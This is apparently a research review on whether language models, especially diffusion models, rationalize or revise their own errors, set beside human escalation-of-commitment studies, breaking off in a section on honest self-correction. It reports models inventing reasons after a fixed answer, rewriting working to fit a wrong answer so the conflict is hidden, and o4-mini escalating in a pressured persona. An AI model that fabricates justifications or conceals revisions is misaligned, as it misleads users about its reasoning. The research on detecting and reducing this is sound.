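The advantage of blanking over overwriting depends on how the decoder chooses which words to revise. Blanking solved only three more problems when the decoder chose words that had confident alternatives, but 23 more when it chose improbable words. Blanking also takes more passes, although Yao found that overwriting still did worse when given more passes. Random blanking eventually did equally well, but took about five times as much computation.

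Replacing LLaDA2.1's editing with this rule improved scores on 15 of 17 benchmarks, with a median gain of about half a point, but took 2.0 to 3.1 times as many passes. On two models not trained in correction, the rule changed accuracy by −0.3 and +0.1 points.

### Wording and claims

Correcting a false "No" about 9677 is harder for a decoder than fixing the wording of "She sell", because it must change the claim and any reasons it has already written for it. The benchmarks mostly don't distinguish between these two kinds of correction, since they measure only whether the final answer was right or how natural the text looked.

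Yao separated garbled answers from reasoning errors on one set of 1,098 Chinese elementary math problems. With editing, LLaDA2.1's smaller model got 194 wrong. In 155 of these, the model reached the right answer in its written reasoning, but the decoder then garbled it, for example by turning 18 into 188 or 32 into 2. The other 39 were reasoning errors. Blanking suspect words cut the garbled answers from 155 to 91, but the reasoning errors only from 39 to 38. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy, from 82.3% to 88.3%, came from better copying of answers the model had already worked out.

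Left-to-right models need such repairs much less. Bie and colleagues report that filling many positions at once produces more errors than left-to-right generation, and they say left-to-right models can correct themselves through long reasoning. But parallel filling can't be the source of every error these methods fix, since ProSeCo also beat an ordinary decoder that filled one token at a time. Some of its extra correct answers may have come from repaired reasoning, though the scores don't show how many.

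The published samples suggest that wording is easier to repair than factual errors. In one pass, SCDD changed "haveulhu a report" to "have received a report" and "an COMM" to "an email", but it left an odd claim in the same sentence that someone was a football club's "seventh deaf head coach". GIDD did once correct a factual error, replacing "France" with "Mexico" in a statement that Mexico City is the largest city in France. The false word didn't fit the words around it, so a decoder that looks for such mismatches could find it.

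A false claim with a made-up reason is different because the words fit one another. Suppose a decoder has written "No, 9677 is not prime, because 13 × 745 = 9677". PRISM scores "No" by its probability given the rest of the sentence. Because "No" agrees with "is not prime", it should score close to 1. The "745" might score low if the model can do the multiplication, but blanking it won't help while the rest of the factorization remains, since no whole number can correctly fill the gap. The decoder would have to blank the answer and the reason together. If they take up five tokens, and each token has a 2% chance of being randomly blanked on a given pass, all five would be blanked on the same pass about three times in a billion. The odds are better if some blanks last for several passes.

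The training examples don't prepare a decoder for this case either, because none of them contain a mistake that the model wrote first and then built an argument on. PRISM and BackPlay insert a model's wrong words into otherwise real text, and ProSeCo's drafts contain only errors that the model made in a single pass. None of the experiments measured how often a decoder withdrew a false claim together with its supporting reasons.

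Revision can also resolve a contradiction by changing the wrong part. In another GIDD sample, Alice has 5 apples, gives 2 to Bob and is left with none. The decoder kept the "none" and changed the gift, so that Alice gave Bob all the apples. This is harmless in an invented story, but if "none" were a wrong answer to someone's question, the same kind of edit would rewrite the working to support it, and the reader couldn't tell that the two had ever disagreed.

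## Diffusion and left-to-right models compared

If models build on their mistakes mainly because they write from left to right, a diffusion model should make fewer false statements than a left-to-right model with the same knowledge. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, April 2026) tested this with two pairs of models. It compared the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, a left-to-right model of similar size and design, and the diffusion model Dream-7B with the left-to-right Qwen2.5-7B. The second pair is the closer match because Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights. All four were base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants. The diffusion models used standard decoding without remasking, so they couldn't revise what they had already written.

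The models answered 5,000 short questions about details in Wikipedia, wrote 250 long answers, and described 2,000 species and medicines that don't exist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the Wikipedia questions and judged the answers. On a sample, its judgments matched those of human annotators 88% of the time.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B (left to right) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B (left to right) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
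|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions the model declined | 28.7% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions answered | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Long answers: share of claims supported | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Long answers: score for accuracy and coverage (0 to 1) | 0.306 | 0.272 | 0.387 | 0.340 |
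| Invented things treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models were less accurate in all three tests. For Dream, the gap in the second row is less clear than it looks, because that row excludes questions a model declined to answer. As a share of all questions, Dream gave fewer wrong answers than Qwen (67% against 73%) but also fewer right ones. LLaDA gave a higher share of wrong answers than LLaMA-3 whether or not declined questions are included.

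With error rates this high, the short questions mostly measure what the models know. A one-name answer also leaves little room for an early error to spread. LLaDA and LLaMA-3 learned from different data, and turning Qwen into Dream changed its weights, which may have erased some of its knowledge. The study is good evidence that standard diffusion decoding doesn't make a model truthful, but it didn't measure how often either kind of model produces justifications for its mistakes. Guo and Tan suspect that early errors persist because later passes can't change them. *Finish First, Perfect Later* (2025) makes the same objection to the common claim that diffusion models can inherently correct themselves.

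The results for instruction-tuned models were mixed. LLaDA2.0-mini and the left-to-right model its developers built it from, Ling-mini-2.0, had almost the same rate of wrong answers on the short questions (89.9% and 90.6%). LLaDA treated only 39% of the invented things as real, compared with 80% for Ling. But nearly half of LLaDA's refusals began with the same stock phrase, so it may have learned to refuse more readily without getting better at distinguishing invented things from real ones.

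Guo and Tan also varied the number of passes for the long answers from 128 to 1,024. Dream's score rose with each increase, while LLaDA's stayed at about 0.27. LLaDA fills in its most confident predictions first, and these are nearly always the next few words, so it writes almost from left to right. Dream jumps ahead more; in an answer about the Teton Range, for example, it placed the word "Park" while the words before it were still blank. Dream can't revise either, so its gain presumably comes from filling in fewer tokens at once, which gives it more context for each choice.

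### Building up to a stray word

Diffusion models can fill in later parts of a text before earlier ones, which may cause a kind of rationalization that left-to-right models can't produce. When asked for the common name of the mushroom *Suillus salmonicolor*, one diffusion model answered "the salmon mushroom or salmon cap" and then explained how to find the area of a triangle. Guo and Tan attribute this to the decoder, which sometimes places a common token, such as a number or a programming keyword, far ahead of the text it has finished. The network then rationalizes the stray token by filling the gap with text that leads up to it.

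In a sample of 200, annotators found such digressions in 58% of Dream's faulty outputs and 38% of LLaDA's. The difference fits the explanation, because Dream jumps ahead more, but Guo and Tan didn't remove a stray token to see whether the digression disappeared. Left-to-right base models also tend to run on into unrelated text after an answer, because they have learned to continue documents, and the digressions in the published examples start at the same point. The annotators didn't label outputs from left-to-right base models for comparison.

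### Asking for the answer first

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested writing order more directly in *Thinking Out of Order* by making a model state its answer before its reasoning. In each of 1,000 problems, the model had to find a few numbers hidden in a long passage, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 7", and calculate the result of a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. The researchers also ran LLaDA with its decoder forced to fill in blanks from left to right.

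| Model and decoding order | Reasoning first | Answer first | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 |
| LLaDA-8B, most confident token first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 |
| LLaDA-8B, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% | 9.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, forced left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 |

Qwen scored much higher than LLaDA when the models could reason before answering, but much lower when they couldn't. The confidence-based and left-to-right runs of LLaDA use the same network, so the difference between them, about 5 points, is the effect of decoding order. The remaining difference of about 46 points between Qwen and left-to-right LLaDA must have other causes. One is that Qwen scored higher when it reasoned first, so its score could drop further. Another may be that LLaDA predicts every blank on every pass, even when it is allowed to fill in only the first,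 so it can do some work on the later reasoning before it answers.

Training also matters. On school math, the gap between the two prompts was 2 points for LLaDA, 46 for Dream and 67 for Qwen. Yu and colleagues suspect that Dream inherited its sensitivity to order from Qwen's weights.

LLaDA did well here by postponing its answer. The model was less confident about harder answers, so its decoder left them until later. The answer was complete after about 10 of 256 passes for X + Y + Z, after 63 for (X + Y) × Z, and after 203 for the hardest formula. LLaDA can't replace a token once it has filled it in, so it never corrected a wrong answer in this test.

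Postponing the answer didn't always work. On the hardest formula, LLaDA got only 1 of 109 problems right. On X + Y − Z, it filled in the answer after about 13 passes, and accuracy stalled at around 55%. Yu and colleagues think producing the answer seemed about as easy as finding the numbers it depends on, so the decoder didn't postpone it.

### An answer that changed, and answers that locked in

DiffusionGemma can replace an answer as well as postpone it. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800. On the third pass, its predictions were split between one-digit and two-digit answers, and 12 was the leading two-digit answer. It then settled on 9. After it worked out the square roots of 400 and 800 in its reasoning, it changed the answer to 8.

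There are 8 squares strictly between the two numbers, from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784. But 400 is also a square, so 9 is right if the endpoints count. The model may not have miscounted, and may only have changed how it interpreted "between". Either way, the answer changed to fit the reasoning, which is the reverse of post hoc rationalization. The timing suggests that the reasoning caused the change, though Engels and colleagues didn't test this by altering the reasoning.

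In other runs, the model got stuck on an early answer. This was common when a new answer would have had a different length, because every later token would then have had to move, but it also happened when no tokens had to move. Engels and colleagues suggest that the model can correct an answer only if it stays uncertain about that answer until the reasoning is done. They don't report how often the model corrected itself or got stuck.

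Some of DiffusionGemma's changes are part of how it calculates the answer. In one task, it had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In successful runs, it often wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The finished text leaves out a step that the model needed. In some failed runs, "Gold" never ranked higher than the second or third most likely token, so the 3 stayed.

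All of this happens within one canvas, and DiffusionGemma writes its canvases from left to right. It did about as well as Gemma 4 in tests of how much a model's written reasoning reveals about what influenced its answers. The left-to-right order may partly explain the similar results, since the responses in those tests ran over many canvases. Engels and colleagues list as an open question how often DiffusionGemma justifies an answer after the fact. They expect this to be easier to study in diffusion models, because researchers can see from the passes whether the answer settled before the explanation.

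### Answers fixed before the reasoning above them

Free decoding order can also cause the rationalization that people hoped it would prevent. If a prompt asks for reasoning first, a left-to-right model has to write the reasoning before the answer, but a diffusion model can fill in the answer at the bottom and then write the reasoning above it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found in *Answer First, Reason Later* that in 73.9% of LLaDA's responses to competition math problems, with a canvas of 512 tokens, the answer was final before half of the reasoning was in place.

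The researchers then let the decoder fill in only positions near the first blank, which made it write almost from left to right. Accuracy rose from 27.5% to 35.6%. On school math it rose from 76.9% to 82.5%, and the restriction corrected 60% of the errors where the decoder had written the answer first but only 16% of the others.

The benefit depended on how many tokens the model had to work with. With 1,024 tokens, LLaDA wrote only 2% of its reasoning after the answer, and the restriction raised accuracy by just 0.4 points. Dream wrote very little reasoning after the answer at any length. On programming tasks, where the answer isn't separate from the working, the restriction had no measurable benefit.

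To test whether the early answer itself lowered accuracy, the researchers turned 640 school math problems into multiple-choice questions and reserved one position for the answer's letter. In one condition, they kept that position blank until about halfway through decoding. In the other, they held back a reasoning token that the model would have filled in at about the same time as the answer. LLaDA scored 90.0% with the answer held back and 87.5% with the reasoning token held back, while Dream scored 69.7% and 55.8%. This is good evidence that answering too early lowers accuracy, although the reserved position made both models answer far earlier than they do in ordinary text.

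Reasoning that a model fills in after its answer is final is literally post hoc rationalization. But the answer isn't necessarily a guess, because the network can run several passes before filling it in. Yeom and colleagues also didn't check whether the late reasoning contained false steps, so the results don't show how often LLaDA made up support for a wrong answer.

### Right answers that disappear

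Diffusion models also sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The network predicts every token on every pass, so researchers can read off a provisional answer before the decoder has filled one in. *Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) did this with LLaDA. On school math with 128-token responses, the final answer was right for 68.5% of questions, but the provisional answer was right on at least one pass for 80.5%. So the model had predicted the right answer at some point for 38% of the questions it finally got wrong. On one question, it predicted the correct answer, 25, on pass 55, but its prediction had changed to 2 by the 64th and last pass.

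With 512-token responses, the gap on school math shrank to 2 points, but on competition math it stayed above 11. The gap overstates the model's ability to solve the problems, because a lucky guess on any pass counts. Taking a vote across all the passes, with more weight on later ones, raised accuracy on the short school math responses only from 68.5% to 70.1%.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward LLaDA for keeping the same answer from pass to pass, whether or not it was right. On Countdown puzzles with 128-token responses, accuracy rose from 21.5% to 38.6%, and on school math from 70.2% to 72.2%. At least on these tasks, the model did better when it changed its answer less. Early answers can also be right. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* cites earlier work in which the correct answer could often be identified halfway through decoding.

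### Why a wrong token comes back

In the opposite failure, the decoder blanks a wrong token and the model fills in the same token again. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, in which every cell has one correct digit, using a version of LLaDA with extra training on worked Sudoku solutions. When a single wrong digit was blanked and everything else was left in place, the model gave the same wrong digit an average probability of 0.87. When the digit was left in place for 16 passes before being blanked, the probability was 0.96.

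In 77 failed puzzles, the researchers used the solution to find and blank every wrong digit in the answer. The model then solved only 6. When they also blanked reasoning around or after the first error, it solved at most 13 with any one setting. This is more direct evidence for the mechanism suggested in *Revise, Don't Freeze*, in which the text around an error comes to fit it and then makes the error look right. The context can't explain every failure, though, since some of the puzzles may have been too hard for the model.

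A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity separated wrong digits from right ones with a score of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for the model's own confidence and 0.5 for chance. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, found signals of correctness in six diffusion models that write code, and also in some left-to-right ones. But using the signal didn't help repair the code. One diffusion model solved 15 of 30 tasks normally and 14 when the researchers pushed its activity in the "correct" direction.

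Oh and colleagues had more success rewriting larger passages. They trained a checker to predict, after every block of 32 tokens, whether the response would end in a right answer. If a right answer seemed unlikely, the decoder wrote four new versions of the block and kept the best. On school math, this raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned LLaDA from 68.7% to 78.8%, for about twice the computation. Of the 154 answers it repaired, 74% first changed in the opening block, where the model sets up the problem. The method works by discarding a bad start before much text depends on it, and a program could do the same with a left-to-right model.

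### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies gives the same mistake to two closely matched models, only one of which can overwrite it, and measures how often each model's later text justifies it. Guo and Tan used diffusion models that couldn't revise their output, and left remasking, which would allow revision, to later work. Yu and colleagues ran one network in several decoding orders, but none of them allowed it to replace a token it had already generated.

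DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 would be a natural pair for such a test. An experimenter could plant "No" as the answer to whether 9677 is prime, let both models continue, and count how often the finished text supports the "No" with a claim that the model rejects when asked separately. The questions should include composite numbers as a control. The planted "No" would have to be on DiffusionGemma's current canvas, since the model can't overwrite the prompt or a finished canvas.

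## Escalation of commitment in people and in language models

People sometimes put more into a failing project because they chose it or have already spent money on it, even though they could stop funding it at any time. This escalation of commitment is the closest human parallel to a model that says 9677 isn't prime and then invents a factor to support its answer. If models defend their mistakes for the same reasons people do, letting them overwrite their text won't be enough to stop them.

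### Staw's experiment

Research on escalation of commitment began with Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). Staw had 240 business students play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The company had to give all of its $10 million for research and development to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Some students studied the figures, chose the division themselves, wrote a short justification and put their names on the case materials. The others read that a predecessor had made the choice.

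The story then jumped ahead five years. Some students learned that the funded division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and some learned the reverse. Staw had decided in advance which result each student would see, regardless of which division had received the money. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

A failing division may be the one that most needs money, so funding it isn't necessarily irrational. The test of escalation is whether people who made the first investment give more than people who inherited it, when both have seen the same bad results. Students whose own choice had failed gave that division $13.07 million on average, while those who had inherited a failed choice gave $9.43 million, a difference of 18% of the budget. When the results were good, responsibility made much less difference ($9.18 million against $8.35 million).

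### Why people might escalate

The best-known explanation is self-justification. As *vicarious entrapment* describes it, people want to think well of themselves, and a failed decision threatens that. If they invest more, the decision may still turn out to be right. This explanation predicts that people who didn't make the original decision will escalate less, as happened in Staw's experiment.

Sunk cost is a different explanation, but it can't fully account for Staw's result. Money that someone has spent and can't recover shouldn't affect what they do next, but it often does, as when people sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. In Staw's study, the company had spent the same $10 million whoever made the choice. People might feel the loss more strongly when they spent the money themselves, but then responsibility is part of the explanation.

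People may also take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as prospect theory holds. Suppose a company has lost $10 million on a project. It can stop there, or spend another $10 million on a plan with a 50% chance of recovering everything. The plan would leave it with a total loss of either $20 million or nothing, so the average loss is $10 million whether it stops or continues. Someone who wants to win back the first $10 million may prefer the gamble, while a newcomer who counts gains and losses only from today may not see anything to win back.

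Nearness to completion is easy to confuse with sunk cost, because a project that has used most of its budget is usually almost finished. *The critical point* reports that Conlon and Garland argued in 1993 that earlier research had mixed up the two and might have exaggerated the effect of money already spent. Continuing a nearly finished project can also be the right decision. If a tunnel needs another $10 million and will be worth $30 million when it opens, the company should finish it whether it has spent $20 million or $90 million.

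People who choose a project usually liked it to begin with, and these explanations leave that out. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, point out that this makes the usual comparison unfair. Everyone who chose Consumer Products presumably preferred it, but the people who inherited that choice include some who would have picked Industrial Products. In two experiments, participants who hadn't made the decision but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Once the researchers accounted for preferences, responsibility had no further effect.

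On this account, the same belief leads to both the original choice and the later reinvestment, and the choice itself has little effect on the reinvestment. Similarly, a model's internal state before it writes may produce both the "No" and the false factorization. In both cases, the later behaviour can look like a defence of the earlier choice even if the choice didn't cause it.

People who want to protect an earlier decision might also look for information that supports it. A widely cited 1987 study reported such a bias. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) ran three experiments, including a direct replication of that study, and found no bias in which information people looked for.

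### What holds up

The evidence for the sunk cost effect is stronger than the evidence for the effect of responsibility. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* analyzed 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger for information technology projects. A later analysis of 98 effect sizes also found a sunk cost effect, but its size depended on the type of decision. Pooled results like these can overstate an effect if experiments that find none are less likely to be published.

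The responsibility effect has not replicated reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's case into Polish and analysed answers from 365 people, about 50% more than in the original study. Participants gave somewhat more money to divisions that had done well, regardless of who had chosen them. Staw's theory predicts an interaction between responsibility and bad results, but this interaction was close to zero (F = 0.15, p = 0.70). Only 11% of participants split the money evenly, so most weren't just choosing the easiest answer. People who did better on tests of numerical skill and reflective thinking were no less likely to escalate, but there was very little escalation in the sample overall.

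Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it in writing, but the replication didn't ask its Polish participants to do this. Białek and colleagues dropped the step because Staw's hypothesis didn't mention it and because writing about a choice also makes it easier to remember. But if writing reasons for a choice commits people to it, the replication removed part of what causes escalation. A version in which only half of the participants who made the first choice write a justification would test this. It would also be closer to what a model does when it answers "No" and then explains why.

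Other attempts have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues list one earlier study that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that didn't find it in marketing, and one that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's result. People can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a project too early because of what they have already spent on it. Since people escalate under some conditions and not others, it would be a mistake to treat escalation as a fixed human tendency that models must have learned.

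### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to make people respond to evidence that a project is failing. The three most effective were judging decision-makers by how they reached a decision instead of by how it turned out, setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if the project missed it, and making failure less threatening. Telling people to write out the advantages and disadvantages of each option was less effective. That instruction is more general than the others, and it leaves people free to list mostly advantages for the option they already favour.

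Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, could not reproduce the effect of judging the process. The idea is appealing because a manager who decided carefully would then have nothing to lose by admitting that the project failed. The researchers' first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible. When that didn't work, they ran a second with a stronger form of accountability. FORRT, an organization that promotes open research and keeps a record of replications, lists the replication as failed.

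Dunegan, a management researcher, tested two remedies in a working organization because most earlier research had used students in controlled settings. Having someone other than the original decision-maker make the later decision reduced escalation under some conditions, but lowering the risk attached to a project's failure did not reduce it. The second remedy is similar to Simonson and Staw's reduction of threat but not identical, since a project can be less risky for the company and still embarrassing for the manager.

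The evidence that handing responsibility to a new decision-maker reduces escalation is also mixed. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested this in a replication, which FORRT labels "mixed". If preferences drive escalation, as the 2009 experiments suggest, a new decision-maker will help only if they view the project differently. Replacing a project's manager with the deputy most enthusiastic about it would probably change little.

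There is little comparable evidence against setting limits in advance, and this remedy depends least on which explanation is right. A rule that ends a project when sales stay below a certain level can work even if the manager feels just as threatened and still believes in the project, as long as someone chooses a sensible limit and enforces it.

### Staw's test on a language model

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted Staw's experiment for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They ran 6,500 trials in four studies. In the first study, o4-mini either chose where to invest the $10 million or inherited a predecessor's choice. It then saw good or bad results and divided the $20 million. Each of the four conditions had 500 trials. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, given to the division that had received the first investment.

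| Who made the first investment | Results | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Bad | 13.07 | 4.65 |
| A predecessor | Bad | 9.43 | 5.18 |
| The participant | Good | 9.18 | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | Good | 8.35 | 14.19 |

The results of the first investment account for about 89% of the variation in o4-mini's allocations, and who made that investment accounts for less than 1%. After bad results, the model gave $0.53 million less to its own earlier choice than to a predecessor's, which is the reverse of escalation. The difference is a small share of the budget, but it is unlikely to be chance because the model's answers varied so little from trial to trial.

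Whether ownership caused the difference is less clear. When o4-mini had made the first choice, the prompt also told it that senior managers were watching its performance and that its job depended on good judgment. When it had inherited the choice, the prompt left out this warning but said that management had been unhappy with the previous leadership. The model also picked its own first division, whereas the researchers drew the predecessor's at random. If o4-mini usually picked the same division, some of the $0.53 million could reflect that division's figures. The experiment is still good evidence that o4-mini doesn't escalate as Staw's students did, because any tendency hidden by these differences would have to be small.

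In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone. In 500 trials, the vice president proposed putting more money into a division that had done badly, and o4-mini never supported this. The other results are harder to interpret. After good results, Barkett and colleagues report a support rate of 5.6% when the vice president wanted to continue with the successful division and 85.8% when he wanted to move to the other one. They describe these figures both as agreement with the vice president and as recommendations to stay with the original division. If the figures measure agreement, o4-mini usually favoured leaving the successful division, which contradicts the first study. If they measure recommendations to stay, it usually recommended the opposite of what the vice president proposed.

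### Two models that discuss the decision

In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. In all 500 trials, the pair was responsible for a first investment that had gone badly. The pair escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) when one copy was the vice president and the other an assistant, and in 249 of 251 (99.2%) when the two were equals.

These counts are consistent with one another. Together they give the reported overall rate of 72.8%, and they reproduce the paper's statistical test. The amounts of money are the problem. The table of results gives the average share that went to Consumer Products as 0.462 in the unequal pairs and 0.992 in the equal pairs. Those are the escalation rates again, written as decimals. The averages also can't be right, because groups of 249 and 251 trials would then have an overall average of

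$$\frac{249 \times 0.462 + 251 \times 0.992}{500} \approx 0.728,$$

while the paper reports 0.487. Somebody probably copied the rates into the wrong column.

The 99.2% could still be right despite the mistake. If Consumer Products was the failing division in about half of the trials, an overall share near one half fits any rate of escalation. But the correct group averages would have shown how much money went to the failing division, and without them the rate is hard to interpret. The paper also doesn't define what counts as escalation in this study. If it means giving the failing division more than half of the money, the single model in the first study never escalated after its own choice failed, since the most it gave was $8 million of the $20 million. Under that definition, discussion would have changed the model's behaviour completely, even in the unequal pairs.

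That would be an important finding, and it could have a simple cause. Each copy reads the other's messages as part of its context, so an early suggestion to stay with the division could gain support with every reply. But the study had no condition in which the pair inherited someone else's failed investment. Even if the 99.2% is correct, we can't tell whether the models stayed with the division because they had chosen it or would have done the same with a predecessor's choice.

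### A character with something to lose

In the fourth study, o4-mini did put most of the money into a failing division. It played a vice president who had championed the division for more than twenty years and had $50 million to allocate. The character was also going through a divorce, paying for a child's college education and afraid of losing their job. Across 2,000 trials, the failing division received 69% of the money on average, and it received at least 60% in 97.45% of trials.

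Barkett and colleagues attribute this to the character's identity and the pressures on them, but they had no comparison group. They instead compared the result with an even split, which a neutral executive wouldn't necessarily choose. The character also owned stock options tied to the failing division, so supporting it could have been a selfish decision about the future, without any loyalty to the past. A useful comparison would have tied the options to the other division or made the vice president a newcomer. The prompt also asked the model to weigh the choice as a leader facing sunk costs and concerned about reputation, which nearly describes escalation to the model.

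Many of the 2,000 answers were also identical. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%, so at least a quarter of the trials must have given exactly the first figure and about another quarter exactly the second. Something in the prompt, or in how the researchers extracted the answers, may have produced such precise, repeated values. Either way, the result is less secure than 2,000 trials would suggest.

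Even a better-controlled version would not settle why the model escalates. The training data contains many stories about executives who refuse to abandon a failing project. A model that plays one convincingly may be predicting what such a person would do, just as it could write dialogue for a jealous husband. The escalation would then come from the role given in the prompt, though it would still matter if a company gave a model a detailed persona and let it make decisions.

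### Broader tests of bias

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including escalation of commitment. In each test, the model answers two versions of a management decision in separate conversations. The versions differ only in the detail meant to trigger the bias. For most biases, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no bias. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation, about the score for answers of 50% in one version and 44% in the other. It scored 0.60 for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number.

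Averaged over the models, scores were strongly negative for two related biases, status-quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) and the disposition effect (investors' tendency to hold losing assets and sell winning ones). This means that the models, unlike people, tended to prefer change. The result fits the first study of o4-mini and counts against the idea that models have absorbed a general human reluctance to give things up.

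Warning models about biases of this kind may not help. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a group of judgment biases that includes sunk cost, anchoring and status-quo bias. Prompts meant to reduce these biases lowered accuracy by 4.4%, although similar prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick whichever option came first. The 4.4% figure covers the whole group, so it doesn't show whether the prompts worsened sunk-cost reasoning in particular.

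### When a model sees its own earlier answer

Investment decisions are very different from a false "No" followed by a false reason. A more direct test is whether seeing its own earlier answer makes a model stick to it. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*. A model answered a question, received advice and then answered again, with its first answer either shown or hidden. Researchers can't run this experiment on people, because they can't erase a person's memory of a choice they have just made.

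When the models, which included Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, could see their first answer, they became more confident in it and changed it less often. Commitment to a choice could explain this, but the theory of self-delusion also predicts it if the model treats its own answer as it would an expert's.

Besides sticking to their own answers, the models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. A person protecting their self-image would probably do the reverse and play down criticism. The combination makes more sense if the models respond too strongly to whatever the context contains, including their own answers and objections to those answers.

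In a 2025 experiment reported in *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Banaji and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then give its opinion of him. Its opinion moved towards the essay's position, and moved further when they had told it that it was free to choose which essay to write. People show a similar pattern. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people can relieve by changing the beliefs. The discomfort is thought to be stronger when they acted freely, because they can't blame anyone else.

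The effect of free choice is the most interesting part of the result, since a model that merely copied the tone of its essay should give the same opinion whether or not it had a choice. A good predictor of human text should show the effect, because an essay that praises a politician is stronger evidence of the author's opinion if the author chose to write it than if a teacher assigned it. A model that infers what the author is like and continues in the same voice would therefore give a more favourable opinion after a freely chosen essay. Psychologists have long made a similar argument about people, who may work out their attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour. GPT-4o's answers are consistent with dissonance, but this kind of inference could also explain them.

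### Persistence without a self-image

A model can stick to an error for reasons other than protecting a self-image. The task may require it to carry a wrong value forward, as in the ledger experiment, or the model may have had little training in retracting errors, as with the self-correction blind spot.

If a model had something like a self-image to protect, it should defend a mistake labeled as its own more than the same mistake attributed to someone else, with the wording and the place in the conversation unchanged. In the closest comparison so far, on the spatial problems of Nam and colleagues, ownership seems to have made little difference, although pressure to agree with the user could have hidden an effect.

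Of the other explanations, preference applies best to language models, since a model that leaned towards "No" before it wrote anything will probably still lean that way afterwards. Sunk cost has no obvious counterpart in a short answer, because the model loses nothing by abandoning the word "No". It is more plausible in a long programming task, where a thousand lines may depend on an early design, but keeping the design can then be sensible, just as finishing a tunnel can be. Loss framing requires someone who stands to lose something, and in the studies of o4-mini this was a character in the prompt.

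This also affects which remedies are worth trying on a model. If the model has no self-image to threaten, making failure less threatening can't achieve much, but setting a limit in advance or switching to a different decision-maker could still work.

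## Designing generation for honest self-correction

Honest self-correction means fixing a mistake and telling the reader if they saw or relied on it. Research on escalation of commitment suggests four ways to encourage it: giving the draft to a reviewer who didn't write it, setting checkpoints in advance, rewarding a sound process, and making it easy to admit an error. The evidence for these remedies in people is mixed, so their effect on models matters more. Another remedy, having the model reason before it answers, has no close counterpart in that research because it prevents the early commitment.

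### Delaying the answer

Tests on models support this remedy well. In the snowballing experiment, thinking step by step removed most of GPT-4's errors. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models also adjust the delay to the problem, giving their first possible answer later on hard competition problems than on easier ones. After that answer, though, the models reflected more on the easier problems, where there were fewer mistakes to find.

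Delaying the answer doesn't help much if the model misunderstands the question no matter how long it reasons, as in the car wash example. It is also impractical when a product has to show the user something immediately.

### Correcting another model's opening

A smartwatch is too small to run a large language model, and a reply from one in the cloud can take several seconds. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shortens the wait by running a model with 8 to 30 million parameters on the device. This model writes and displays the first four to eight words, and a large model in the cloud continues from there. The large model can't change the opening because the user may already have read it. A decoder that can overwrite its own tokens would face the same problem.

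This design combines two of the remedies by having a reviewer that didn't write the draft take over at a point fixed in advance. If the opening is wrong, the large model follows one of three sets of instructions. The table shows how it handled an opening that mistakenly described TFLite Micro, which is software, as a company.

| Mode | Instruction | How the large model continued |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Start a new line with "Correction:" and give the right content in one sentence | "Correction: TFLite Micro is not a company" |
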